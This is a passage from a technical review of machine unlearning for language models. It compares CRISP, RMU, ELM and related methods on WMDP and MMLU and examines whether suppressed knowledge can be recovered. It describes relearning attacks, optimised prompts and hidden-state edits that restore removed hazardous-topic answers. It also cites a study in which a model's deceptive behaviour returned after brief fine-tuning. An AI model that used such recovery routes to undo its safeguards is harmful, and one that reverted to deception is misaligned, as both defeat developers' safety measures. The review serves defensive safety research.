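| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 84.4 | 92.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 4.2 | 44.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 4.8 | 43.4 | 59.3 |

On Llama, RMU scores better than CRISP in every column. On Gemma, CRISP removes more of the target knowledge and preserves more MMLU accuracy, while RMU preserves slightly more knowledge of similar topics. These results don't suggest that feature selection makes CRISP more precise in general.

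Both methods also damaged knowledge of similar topics far more than the CRISP paper suggests, and most of the damage appeared on open-ended questions. On similar topics, CRISP's Llama model answered 76.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 43.4% of open-ended ones, down from 79.3%. Ashuach and colleagues measured retained knowledge only by multiple choice, so they could have missed such losses.

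The benign data probably explains part of the difference. Suslik and colleagues used 300 sentences from across Wikipedia for each subject. The features that separate Harry Potter from all of Wikipedia will include many that respond to fantasy fiction, and a retain loss on random articles does little to protect those. CRISP used general biology as its benign data, which gave it a better chance of sparing knowledge closely related to its target. The results from Suslik and colleagues are a fairer guide to what a developer would get without carefully matched data.

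Model size may matter too. Gandikota and colleagues applied ELM to Qwen2.5-32B, where it cut the WMDP biology score from 82.7% to 33.1% and the MMLU score only from 80.8% to 78.4%. ELM no longer needed its fluency loss term in models of this size. Ashuach and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether CRISP's fluency problem would also shrink in larger models.

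### Low scores from broken models

A model that writes nonsense also gets a low WMDP score. Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM's three losses on Zephyr-7B, and their results show how hard it can be to detect such a model. They measured fluency by "reverse perplexity", which is lower when a second language model assigns the text a higher probability, so a lower value usually means more fluent text.

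| Version of ELM | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| Without the fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Without the retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |

The version without the retain loss has the best WMDP scores but is useless, as its MMLU score shows. The version without the fluency loss is more troublesome because WMDP and MMLU together would not have revealed its problem. It scores slightly better than the full method on WMDP and loses less than a point on MMLU, but it writes gibberish when someone asks about the erased subject.

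Even the fluency measure can mislead, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so can look more fluent than good writing. In the same paper, the Llama3-8B model damaged by RMU has a reverse perplexity of 4.1, compared with 9.1 for the original. Ashuach and colleagues' ratings by a language model are better in this respect, because the rating model is told to count repetition as a fault.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods, not including CRISP, for collapse in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They compared each method's damage to three kinds of knowledge: the WMDP questions, neighbouring MMLU subjects such as virology and computer security, and the rest of MMLU. On Llama-3.1-8B, four of the methods reduced WMDP accuracy to chance. All four damaged the neighbouring subjects as much as WMDP, and badly damaged general knowledge.

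Gradient Ascent, one of the 12 methods, removed 55.1% of the original WMDP accuracy and 57.4% of the accuracy on neighbouring subjects. RMU was the most selective by this measure, with losses of 48.4% and 27.9%. Ataee and Triantafillou also found that collapsed models regained almost nothing after brief retraining on the target subject, so collapse can make a method look durable as well as effective.

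CRISP's results don't fit this pattern. Its models kept their MMLU scores and nearly all their knowledge of related biology, and their continuations mostly stayed on topic. But their fluency fell on the target subject, and ELM's ablation shows that a partial collapse there can lower WMDP scores without affecting MMLU. Such a collapse could explain some of CRISP's drop in WMDP. One could test this directly by asking the edited models the WMDP questions, letting them write freely, and counting how many responses contain any answer.

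### Whether choosing features does the work

CRISP differs from RMU in its loss, adapters, layers and extra coherence data, as well as in its list of features. A control that suppressed randomly chosen features and kept everything else the same would isolate the effect of the list, but Ashuach and colleagues report none.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with versions whose decoder, which holds the features' writing directions, stayed frozen during training. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary SAE scored 0.720 on a test of editing the model through its features, and the frozen version scored 0.562. On a test of recognising a concept from a single feature, they scored 0.721 and 0.669. The frozen version did worse on both tests, but well enough that a good result with an SAE is weak evidence that its learned features were responsible.

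#### Seo and Kim's audit

Seo and Kim ran the missing control, though with a different method and on a different kind of model, the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B-Instruct. It starts from a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, whereas most language models generate one token at a time.

They trained SAEs at layers 16, 24 and 30 and scored each feature by its mean squared activation on cybersecurity text minus that on WikiText. The 64 best features at each layer supplied the directions to suppress. As in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, QR decomposition turned their writing directions into a set of perpendicular vectors, the columns of a matrix $Q_\ell$. A rank-32 LoRA adapter then trained on

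$$L = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\lVert Q_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{h}_\ell(t) \rVert_2^2\right] + L_{\text{retain}} + 10\,L_{\text{MCQ}}.$$

On target text, the first term shrinks the part of the hidden state that lies along the chosen directions. $L_{\text{retain}}$ trains the model to fill in a masked token in benign text. $L_{\text{MCQ}}$ keeps the model's preferences among the four answers to each of 461 MMLU practice questions close to the original model's.

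For comparison, Seo and Kim replaced the selected directions with two kinds of random ones and left the rest of the procedure alone. One set came from SAE features drawn at random, and the other from purely random (Gaussian) directions in the hidden state. After 300 training steps with $\lambda = 0.2$, the results were:

| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | Cybersecurity points lost per MMLU point lost |
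|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03 | 64.61 | – |
| Gaussian | 32.36 | 62.19 | 4.4 |
| Random SAE features | 30.23 | 61.69 | 4.4 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.82 | 60.34 | 3.8 |

Suppressing random directions removed well over half of the model's above-chance score on cybersecurity and lowered its MMLU score by about two and a half points. Because random directions have nothing to do with cybersecurity, this selectivity must come from the data. The suppression loss acts only on cybersecurity text, the other losses limit changes on benign text and MMLU-style questions, and the adapter learns to tell the two apart. Training without the suppression term left both scores almost unchanged, so the extra training alone didn't cause the drops.

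Selecting features lowered the cybersecurity score by 5.5 points more than using Gaussian directions did, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.9. But it also lowered MMLU by 1.85 more points, and the last column shows no gain in efficiency. That column is slightly biased against the selected features, since the last few points above chance are probably the hardest to remove. Comparing the methods across a range of strengths avoids this bias. The table also gives the share of empty responses when the models wrote their own answers to 100 cybersecurity questions.

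| $\lambda$ | Cybersecurity, selected (%) | Cybersecurity, Gaussian (%) | MMLU, selected (%) | MMLU, Gaussian (%) | Empty answers, selected (%) | Empty answers, Gaussian (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 38.00 | 38.10 | 63.25 | 63.96 | 28 | 34 |
| 0.05 | 34.17 | 36.64 | 62.74 | 63.36 | 54 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 33.77 | 35.38 | 62.08 | 62.71 | 87 | 49 |
| 0.2 | 26.82 | 32.36 | 60.34 | 62.19 | 91 | 90 |
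| 0.4 | 25.36 | 25.87 | 54.10 | 58.22 | 85 | 61 |

Neither selected nor Gaussian directions are better at every strength. At the weak end, Gaussian directions at 0.05 did better than selected ones at 0.025 on both benchmarks. In the middle, selected directions at 0.05 and Gaussian ones at 0.1 have the same MMLU score, and the selected ones are 1.2 points lower on cybersecurity, a difference small enough to be chance. Near the strong end, selected directions look somewhat better. They scored 26.8% on cybersecurity, while linear interpolation between the last two Gaussian results gives about 29.3% at the same MMLU score.

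The empty answers undermine that last advantage. At $\lambda = 0.2$, about 90% of responses were empty, whichever directions Seo and Kim suppressed. The benchmark score didn't reflect this because it only compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. In the original model, the combined median probability of those letters at the answer position was 98%. After the selected directions were suppressed, it was 0.22%, so the score depended on which of four near-zero probabilities was largest. On 24 of the 100 questions, the benchmark marked the model correct although the model wrote nothing when asked.

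The MMLU scores may hide a similar problem. $L_{\text{MCQ}}$ preserves only the relative probabilities of the four letters, so it would allow all four to fall together. In a later set of weaker runs, the models also left 12% of MMLU questions blank with selected features, 31% with random SAE features and under 3% with Gaussian directions.

Those runs repeated the training from three random starts with $\lambda = 0.025$. Training with the selected feature directions lowered the cybersecurity score to 41.2% on average, and training with random Gaussian directions lowered it to 41.1%, with nearly equal MMLU scores. The selected directions carry more of the hidden state than the random ones, so the same $\lambda$ pushes harder on them. When Seo and Kim raised the Gaussian weights to make the initial push equal, the Gaussian score fell to 40.5%, with slightly more damage to MMLU.

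One further experiment favours selected features over Gaussian directions. With a newly trained SAE at layer 16 alone, selected features at $\lambda = 0.025$ lowered the cybersecurity score to 40.2%. Gaussian directions with a matched push at $\lambda = 0.1$ lowered it to 42.6%, with nearly the same MMLU score. But the selected version gave valid answers to 18 of 25 test questions, compared with 22 for the Gaussian version. The experiment was also run only once, and Seo and Kim chose its settings after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks.

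#### How much of this applies to CRISP

Seo and Kim's results show that a LoRA adapter with well-separated target and benign data can look fairly selective whatever it suppresses. They don't show that CRISP's features are idle, because the two methods differ in ways that could favour CRISP:

| | CRISP | Seo and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes one token after another | Fills in masked tokens |
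| Suppression loss | Lowers the features' activations | Shrinks the hidden state along writing directions |
| Benign data | General biology, or ordinary code and computing text | WikiText and MMLU practice questions |
| Retain loss | Holds whole hidden states in place | Preserves some predictions |
| SAEs | Public collections | Trained for the study |

The most important difference between Seo and Kim's method and CRISP is probably the loss. The mismatch between a feature's activation and its writing direction matters more for Seo and Kim's loss than for CRISP's. On new texts, at two of three stages of generation, Seo and Kim found that the selected features were more active on target text, while the hidden state was larger along those features' writing directions on benign text. CRISP's stronger retain loss may also explain why its models kept writing.

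A random-feature control would be easy to add to CRISP, but it would be too weak because most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, leaving almost nothing to suppress. A fair control would suppress features that are as active on virology text as the chosen ones but equally active on general biology text. Ashuach and colleagues already list such "shared" features. If suppressing them lowered WMDP scores nearly as much with as little damage, most of the effect would come from the adapter and the data rather than the choice of features. This test is more important because CRISP's loss, as printed, may penalize all features, and that penalty would have the same effect whichever features were chosen.

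Some evidence from image generation suggests that an SAE can improve precision without improving removal. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) removes a person's likeness from a model's pictures at inference time. Its ablation applied the same kind of edit to SAE features and directly to the hidden state. The direct edit erased the person slightly better, but the SAE edit changed other people's faces less. CRISP is also designed to limit such side effects, although this method, unlike CRISP, does not change the model's weights.

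### A test on robots

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the same basic method to correct a robot's behaviour. Their models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. In a common failure, which Lee and colleagues call state hallucination, the robot closes its gripper on empty air, moves to the destination and opens the gripper there, as if it had picked the object up.

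The researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the parts of the hidden state that represent the image. They then sorted test runs into clean successes, failures with hallucination and other failures, and looked for features that were most active in the failures with hallucination. Each candidate was a feature paired with a region of the image, such as the gripper or the target object. They chose the five best pairs as targets and trained a LoRA adapter to lower the pairs' squared activations on runs with hallucination.

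The retain loss raises the activations of five pairs associated with success, whereas CRISP's holds hidden states at their original values. This suits the goal, which is to improve the original behaviour.

The tests covered two models in simulation, OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark and π0.5 on RoboCasa. The percentages are consistent with totals of 50 and 105 runs.

| Setting | Method | Runs with hallucination (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Completed without hallucination (%) |
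|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 70.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| OpenVLA | Gradient Ascent | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | Feature suppression | 44.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| π0.5 | None | 40.0 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| π0.5 | Gradient Ascent | 60.0 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| π0.5 | Feature suppression | 22.9 | 54.3 | 52.4 |

Collapse can't explain this result, because a robot that hallucinated less only by doing less wouldn't also complete more tasks. Gradient Ascent did cause collapse. It cut one type of hallucination, opening an empty gripper at the destination, to zero in both settings, most likely because the robot seldom reached the destination.

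Lee and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, in 50 runs across the two models. Clean successes rose by 20 percentage points on average, and failures with hallucination fell by 22. Over the whole study, 89% of what the models did correctly before the change remained correct.

Lee and colleagues did not test random features either, but their comparison of selection rules comes closer to such a test than anything in the CRISP experiments. The original models hallucinated in an average of 55.0% of runs and completed about 34% of tasks. When the researchers averaged each feature over the whole image before choosing, the altered models hallucinated in 45.8% of runs and completed 42.7% of tasks. Choosing by region roughly doubled the improvement, with hallucinations in 33.5% of runs and 56.2% of tasks completed.

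The choice of features evidently made a difference in this setting. Removing the retain loss mattered less, lowering completed tasks by one point and clean successes by about four. Still, stopping a robot from repeating one mistake is easier than removing a body of knowledge from a model, because nobody is trying to make the robot repeat the mistake and it only has to change what it usually does.

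## Whether the suppressed knowledge is gone

Saying that a model has lost its knowledge of virology can mean that it no longer gives the right answers, that the chosen features are no longer active, or that nobody can recover the information. Ashuach and colleagues tested the answers models gave after CRISP training. The training loss is designed to make the chosen features inactive, but they don't report how active those features were after training, so it isn't clear how close CRISP came to that goal. They also leave open whether the information can be recovered. They warn that it may survive in distributed form, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction to future work.

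### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the suppressed model and measure how much of its original score returns. The test is most informative when the training examples don't contain the answers to the test questions. If a few passages of ordinary biology restore a model's virology score, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, because those passages can't have taught it virology.

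RMU failed a test of this kind. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered a model's WMDP biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the benign data raised the score to 62.4%, recovering about 94% of the loss.

Suppressed knowledge also returned in other tests. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B regained an average of 27 percentage points across biology and cybersecurity. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery for methods similar to RMU after fine-tuning on a few target or related examples.

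How much knowledge a model recovers depends heavily on the later training. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a very low learning rate recovered almost nothing. At twice that rate, ten passes over the data raised RMU's recovery score from 0.035 to 0.999. But that data included the forgotten examples, which a model that had never seen them would also learn. For this reason, the experiment also includes a "gold" reference model, presumably one trained without the target data.

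Merging an adapter into the weights stops a user from detaching it, but gives little protection against attempts to restore the suppressed behaviour. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) used fine-tuning to remove a deceptive behaviour and then tried to bring it back. After ten examples, the version with a separate adapter had already failed, while the merged model still behaved well, with about 2% to 3% of its test answers flagged. After 25 examples, 88.3% of the merged model's answers were flagged.

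Ashuach and colleagues ran no relearning test. Results for RMU are only a rough guide to what such a test would show, because RMU trains different weights towards a different target. Rerouting is more similar to their method because it also trains LoRA adapters.

### Models that never learned the subject

The ideal comparison for an unlearned model is one trained from scratch without the target data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this the gold standard but says it is infeasible for modern language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did it at a moderate size, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on all the data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

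O'Brien and colleagues' simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In the last part of training, they used a less strict version that passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as safe. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce general abilities. For comparison, they also applied Rerouting to the unfiltered model, with and without extra training against attacks on its hidden states.

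They then fine-tuned the models on expert biology text for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the Rerouting models did. Fine-tuning on WikiText, which has little to do with biological threats, also quickly undid Rerouting but didn't change the filtered models' scores on that subject. If CRISP behaves like Rerouting, a company could accidentally undo the suppression by fine-tuning a downloaded model on its own documents.

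The filtered models' results also affect how to interpret CRISP's main result. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a second test that never shows the model the options together and bases the score on the probability the model assigns to each answer's text. The filtered models, which had never learned the material, scored at chance on that test but did somewhat better than the Rerouting models on the multiple-choice questions.

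A score of 25% is too low a baseline for ignorance on WMDP, because always choosing the longest answer would score well above that. CRISP's Llama model scores 31%, which is also well below what the longest-answer rule would get. Part of its fall from 68% may come from losing the ability to handle multiple-choice questions about viruses. That would be a change in how the model treats the subject, which further training could easily reverse.

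A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, because it reads and reasons normally. Rerouting made models worse at using such information, and O'Brien and colleagues got the best results by combining it with filtering. But none of their models resisted an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then asked it questions with the relevant passage supplied. Filtering also doesn't help a developer whose model is already trained.

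### Why the knowledge comes back

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the hidden states. They recorded the outputs of every MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B on target text and computed their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the outputs vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variance, and each of the remaining minor components accounts for little.

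Let $\mathbf{v}_k$ be component $k$, and let $\mathbf{h}_0$, $\mathbf{h}_u$ and $\mathbf{h}_r$ be the same vector in the original model, after unlearning and after relearning. Xiao and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{change}_k = \frac{|(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_0)\cdot\mathbf{v}_k|}{\sum_j |(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_0)\cdot\mathbf{v}_j|}, \qquad \text{recovery}_k = \frac{(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_r)\cdot\mathbf{v}_k}{(\mathbf{h}_u - \mathbf{h}_0)\cdot\mathbf{v}_k}.$$

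A component's change ratio is its share of the total movement caused by unlearning. Its recovery ratio is the fraction of its own movement that relearning reversed. Suppose there are two components, and a vector moves from $(10, 1)$ to $(2, 0.5)$ in unlearning and then to $(9, 0.6)$ in relearning. The dominant component has a change ratio of $8/8.5$, or 94%, and a recovery ratio of $7/8$, or 88%. The minor component has a change ratio of 6% and a recovery ratio of 20%.

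Real models showed the same pattern. Unlearning moved the outputs mostly along the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement, but much less of the movement along minor components.

The change ratio is the weaker half of this evidence because it measures absolute movement, so the components with the largest values almost automatically score highest. In Xiao and colleagues' own theory, a dominant component typically moves in proportion to how much it normally varies, so each dominant component changes by a similar fraction of its usual range.

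For recovery, the theory gives

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. If a component recovers 95% in 30 steps, one with a hundredth of its variance recovers only 3% in that time and needs 3,000 steps to reach 95%. Read literally, the formula promises a delay and not a permanent removal. Xiao and colleagues add an argument that training examples give conflicting signals about minor components, so even long training on related text may not restore them. Both arguments treat training as approximately linear.

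#### Moving the changes to minor components

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) subtracts the dominant components from the hidden state before computing the suppression loss, so changes along those components don't reduce the loss. In the experiments, MCU removed eight directions for biology and 32 for cybersecurity, including the average hidden state in each count.

MCU modifies an existing loss. Xiao and colleagues applied it to the losses of RMU and MLP Breaking, a method that resembles Rerouting but acts on the outputs of MLP blocks. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier method that removes common directions from the gradients. They compared MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly.

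In the relearning test, Xiao and colleagues suppressed a set of facts, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. They split the set so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. The scores below are the average probability that the model gives to the right answer.

| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning (%) | Cybersecurity, after relearning (%) | Biology, after unlearning (%) | Biology, after relearning (%) |
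|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| Gradient Ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
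| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The best combinations improve on RMU. With MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU together, the model regained less than six points in either subject, and its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original 65.1%. With RMU, the model regained 23 to 26 points, and its MMLU score had already fallen to 52.8% in the cybersecurity test and 45.5% in the biology test.

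MCU accounts for only part of the reduction in relearned scores. Without CIR, it lowered them by one to four points. For MLP Breaking, CIR produced most of the reduction, and adding MCU lowered the scores by another 5.6 points in cybersecurity and 3.3 in biology. SAM did better than MCU in cybersecurity when each was added to the same base, although Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited and inconsistent.

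These differences are uncertain because the test sets are small. The held-out fifths contain about 41 of the 203 cybersecurity questions and 29 of the 144 biology questions. The relearned score is also the highest smoothed value over 100 passes through the data, which raises every figure slightly. After Gradient Ascent, the model scored five points higher in biology than it had before it was altered.

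Still, one control supports the explanation well. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 37.6%, almost the same as without MCU. Subtracting 32 middle-ranking components gave 36.9%. MCU also reduced the amount regained in all six tests on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

#### Adapters and CRISP

The measurements of change and recovery came from models with all their weights trained. Xiao and colleagues repeated them with LoRA adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64, using Gradient Ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking. In all 16 combinations of rank and method, the dominant components again changed the most and recovered the most. So a low rank isn't enough to make the changes from unlearning last. The ranks tested include the one CRISP used for biology. These experiments didn't test MCU with an adapter.

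They didn't test CRISP or any other loss on SAE features, but their theory suggests that changes to widely shared signals should recover fastest. CRISP picks features that are active on many more target tokens than benign ones, which favours signals that most virology passages share. Checking whether CRISP's changes recover quickly would require only the model's hidden states before suppression, after it and after relearning.

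### What a frozen SAE can miss

CRISP's SAEs could also show which features come back in a relearning test. Detecting no returning features would be weaker evidence than detecting some, because the SAEs can detect only the features they learned from the original model.

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) examined how well a pretrained SAE describes what an adapter adds. He or she trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Gemma-2-9B with 10,000 examples of instructions and answers. At each of six layers, Prasanth K subtracted the original model's hidden states from the adapted model's and trained a new SAE on the differences.

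The pretrained Gemma Scope SAEs reconstructed the differences worse than an output of all zeros would have, with errors 1.13 to 2.46 times as large as the differences themselves. The new SAEs' errors on fresh text were 0.34 to 0.65 times as large as the differences. Prasanth K also matched each new feature to the Gemma Scope feature with the most similar writing direction, and the average cosine between them was only about 0.07.

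Both results need careful interpretation. A difference between two hidden states is not itself a hidden state, and the Gemma Scope SAEs were never trained on anything like it, so some of their failure comes from the unusual input. Each cosine is for the best match among 16,384 candidates, and in 3,584 dimensions the best of that many random directions would also have a cosine of about 0.07. Prasanth K instead compares the cosine with about zero, which is the expected value for a single pair of random directions.

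The typical new feature is therefore no closer to the old ones than expected by chance. This might be because adapters write in new directions, or because many of the new features barely trained and kept their random starting directions. A second comparison, between the main subspaces of the two sets of features, found an average angle of about 74°, slightly smaller than the roughly 77° expected for random subspaces of that size.

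These adapters learned to follow instructions, with no training loss on any feature. CRISP's suppression loss passes through the pretrained SAEs, so at least part of its adapter's effect must appear in their features. The study shows that an adapter can change hidden states in ways that a pretrained SAE represents poorly, and information about viruses could survive there. It doesn't show that such an SAE misrepresents virus features in a suppressed model.

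*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) gives a more direct example, in which features were suppressed at run time. Optimised changes to the hidden state restored 90 of 91 suppressed answers to biology questions, while the measured activations of the suppressed features didn't change. The optimisation targeted the correct answers, so it may have supplied some of the missing information. Even so, the model could give the suppressed answers without the features that were supposed to represent them.

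### Restoring erased concepts in image models

Researchers can restore a suppressed model's missing activations, without retraining it, and see whether the behaviour returns. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers this way, restoring SAE features of the forgotten class. If accuracy on that class rises, it counts the features as suppressed rather than deleted.

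Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, extended the idea to image generators. They studied versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which six methods had erased concepts such as cats, Monet's style, Pikachu and nudity. For each concept, they compared prompts that differ only in the target, such as "cat" and "dog", and trained SAEs on the original model's activations. They then looked for features that respond to the concept in the original model but much less in the erased one.

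They built a fixed set of directions from 30 such features and added them to the erased model's activations at every step of generation, without changing the prompt or the weights. As a control, they added equally strong combinations of random features. They counted a concept as recovered if an automatic detector's detection rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random features and its scores were significantly higher.

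Of 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 were suitable for the test. Shi and colleagues used two rules to choose where in the network to add the directions. One rule led to recovery of the concept in 22 cases, the other in 37, and at least one of them in 40. Those 40 included 26 of the 28 cases involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving styles and copyrighted characters or logos.

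The figure of 40 is generous because it takes the better of two attempts on the same test images, and Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory. The detector also accepted some images with cat fur but no cat. In a fresh test with the procedure fixed beforehand, it found cats in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random features. That difference would have missed their original 20-point margin. On another image model, the result was 11 of 48 against 8 of 48. Human raters were more favourable in one small sample of cats, judging that 10 of 20 images showed the cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

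These results are hard to use as evidence of hidden knowledge because the added directions come from the original model and so carry information about the concept. Shi and colleagues found that the directions can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They conclude only that the erased model still responds to the supplied directions, and leave open how much knowledge it kept on its own. Running the same experiment on a model never trained on the concept would help distinguish what the directions supply from what the erased model kept.

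For CRISP, an equivalent test would add the original activations of the chosen virus features back to the suppressed model and ask it the WMDP questions again. If the model then answered correctly, that would suggest the later layers can still use them. This seems likely, since CRISP leaves every layer after the ninth unchanged.

### What a sound test would include

Trying to recover suppressed knowledge can itself give a model new information. Feng and colleagues argue that many published tests don't rule this out, and their experiments show that it happens. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates the TOFU benchmark, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions it hadn't trained on, although it couldn't have known about these people beforehand. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. A relearning test on TOFU could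 therefore show "recovery" in a model that had forgotten everything about the invented authors.

Feng and colleagues also worry that a prompt tuned by an optimiser to bring out suppressed knowledge could supply the answers itself. Łucki and colleagues used such prompts, 100 tokens long, to raise accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that storing enough answers to reach that score would take about 1,430 bits, and that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500. But the optimiser had seen fewer than ten of the questions, so the prompt can't have contained the answers to the rest. A general trick for guessing seems likelier, given how well choosing the longest answer works on WMDP.

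Results from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models offer some support for this. Optimised changes to the hidden states raised the models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the test without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the models had learned a way of answering multiple-choice questions rather than facts about biology.

Whether the knowledge appears to be gone can depend on how the question is asked. With one optimised prompt, the model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when it had to write its answer. Relearning restored the letter-based scores of models suppressed with RMU and NPO, but not their scores based on the probability of each answer's text, especially for NPO. Contrary to the usual pattern, short prompts in another test could elicit written answers from the NPO model more often than from the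 original.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers limit and report how much information an attack could add, and test for leaks in several question formats. They also suggest memorisation tests, which look for very short prompts that make a model produce a particular text. Finding such a prompt is strong evidence that the information remains, but failing to find one is inconclusive.

These objections don't show that RMU removed the knowledge, since five benign examples contain far too little information to teach the answers to about 400 biology questions. But they do make a relearning curve hard to interpret without knowing whether the suppressed model learns the subject faster than a model that never knew it.

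O'Brien and colleagues have released models that allow this comparison. Someone could train SAEs on their unfiltered model, use CRISP to suppress its knowledge of biological threats and merge the adapter. They could then give this model and a filtered one the same further training, in separate runs on WikiText, general biology and part of the target data, and draw the test questions from the rest of the target data. If the CRISP model regained its score within a few dozen steps while the filtered model needed thousands, CRISP had left the knowledge in the weights.

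The test would need written-answer questions as well as multiple-choice ones, to catch empty answers. Several training runs with different random starts would show how much the curves vary by chance. Recording the chosen features throughout would show whether the score returned while they stayed at zero. If it did, the model would be using a route that CRISP's SAEs don't cover.

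## Run-time clamping and direct weight edits as alternatives

A developer can also act on SAE features without fine-tuning, either by keeping the weights fixed and changing feature values each time the model runs, or by calculating new weights directly. Both methods need less computation to set up than fine-tuning. Experiments with them also suggest that setting a feature to zero may not be enough, which would be a problem for CRISP.

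### Clamping to negative values

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested the simplest kind of run-time clamping. Whenever a chosen feature is active on a token, they set its activation to a fixed value $-c$. With $a_i$ for the feature's original activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for its writing direction, the hidden state becomes

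$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (a_i + c)\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

If $c = 0$, this removes exactly the feature's contribution to the hidden state. A larger $c$ moves the hidden state further in the same direction, past the point where that contribution is zero.

The main example is a feature at layer 9 of the 18-layer gemma-2b-it that responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. The researchers clamped it while the model answered a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model originally gave the right answer, A, a probability above 99%, and setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. The probability began to fall at clamp values between −10 and −15. By about −20, the model gave the wrong answer, C, a probability above 99%. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions didn't drop until the clamp went beyond −30.

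The feature's highest activation on WMDP text was about 11. On a token where it is 5, clamping to −20 moves the hidden state by 25 units, five times as far as removing the feature would. An edit that large could work in any direction by disrupting the model. To test this, Farrell and colleagues intervened when the original features activated but pushed the hidden state along the writing directions of random features. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions were much less effective and did more damage. In gemma-2b-it, they worked just as well, so the content of the chosen features may not have mattered there.

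Clamping several features at once in gemma-2-2b-it lowered WMDP biology scores about as much as RMU did. Clamping did more harm than RMU to the model's performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions, but less to its predictions of ordinary web text.

### Why zero might still be enough for CRISP

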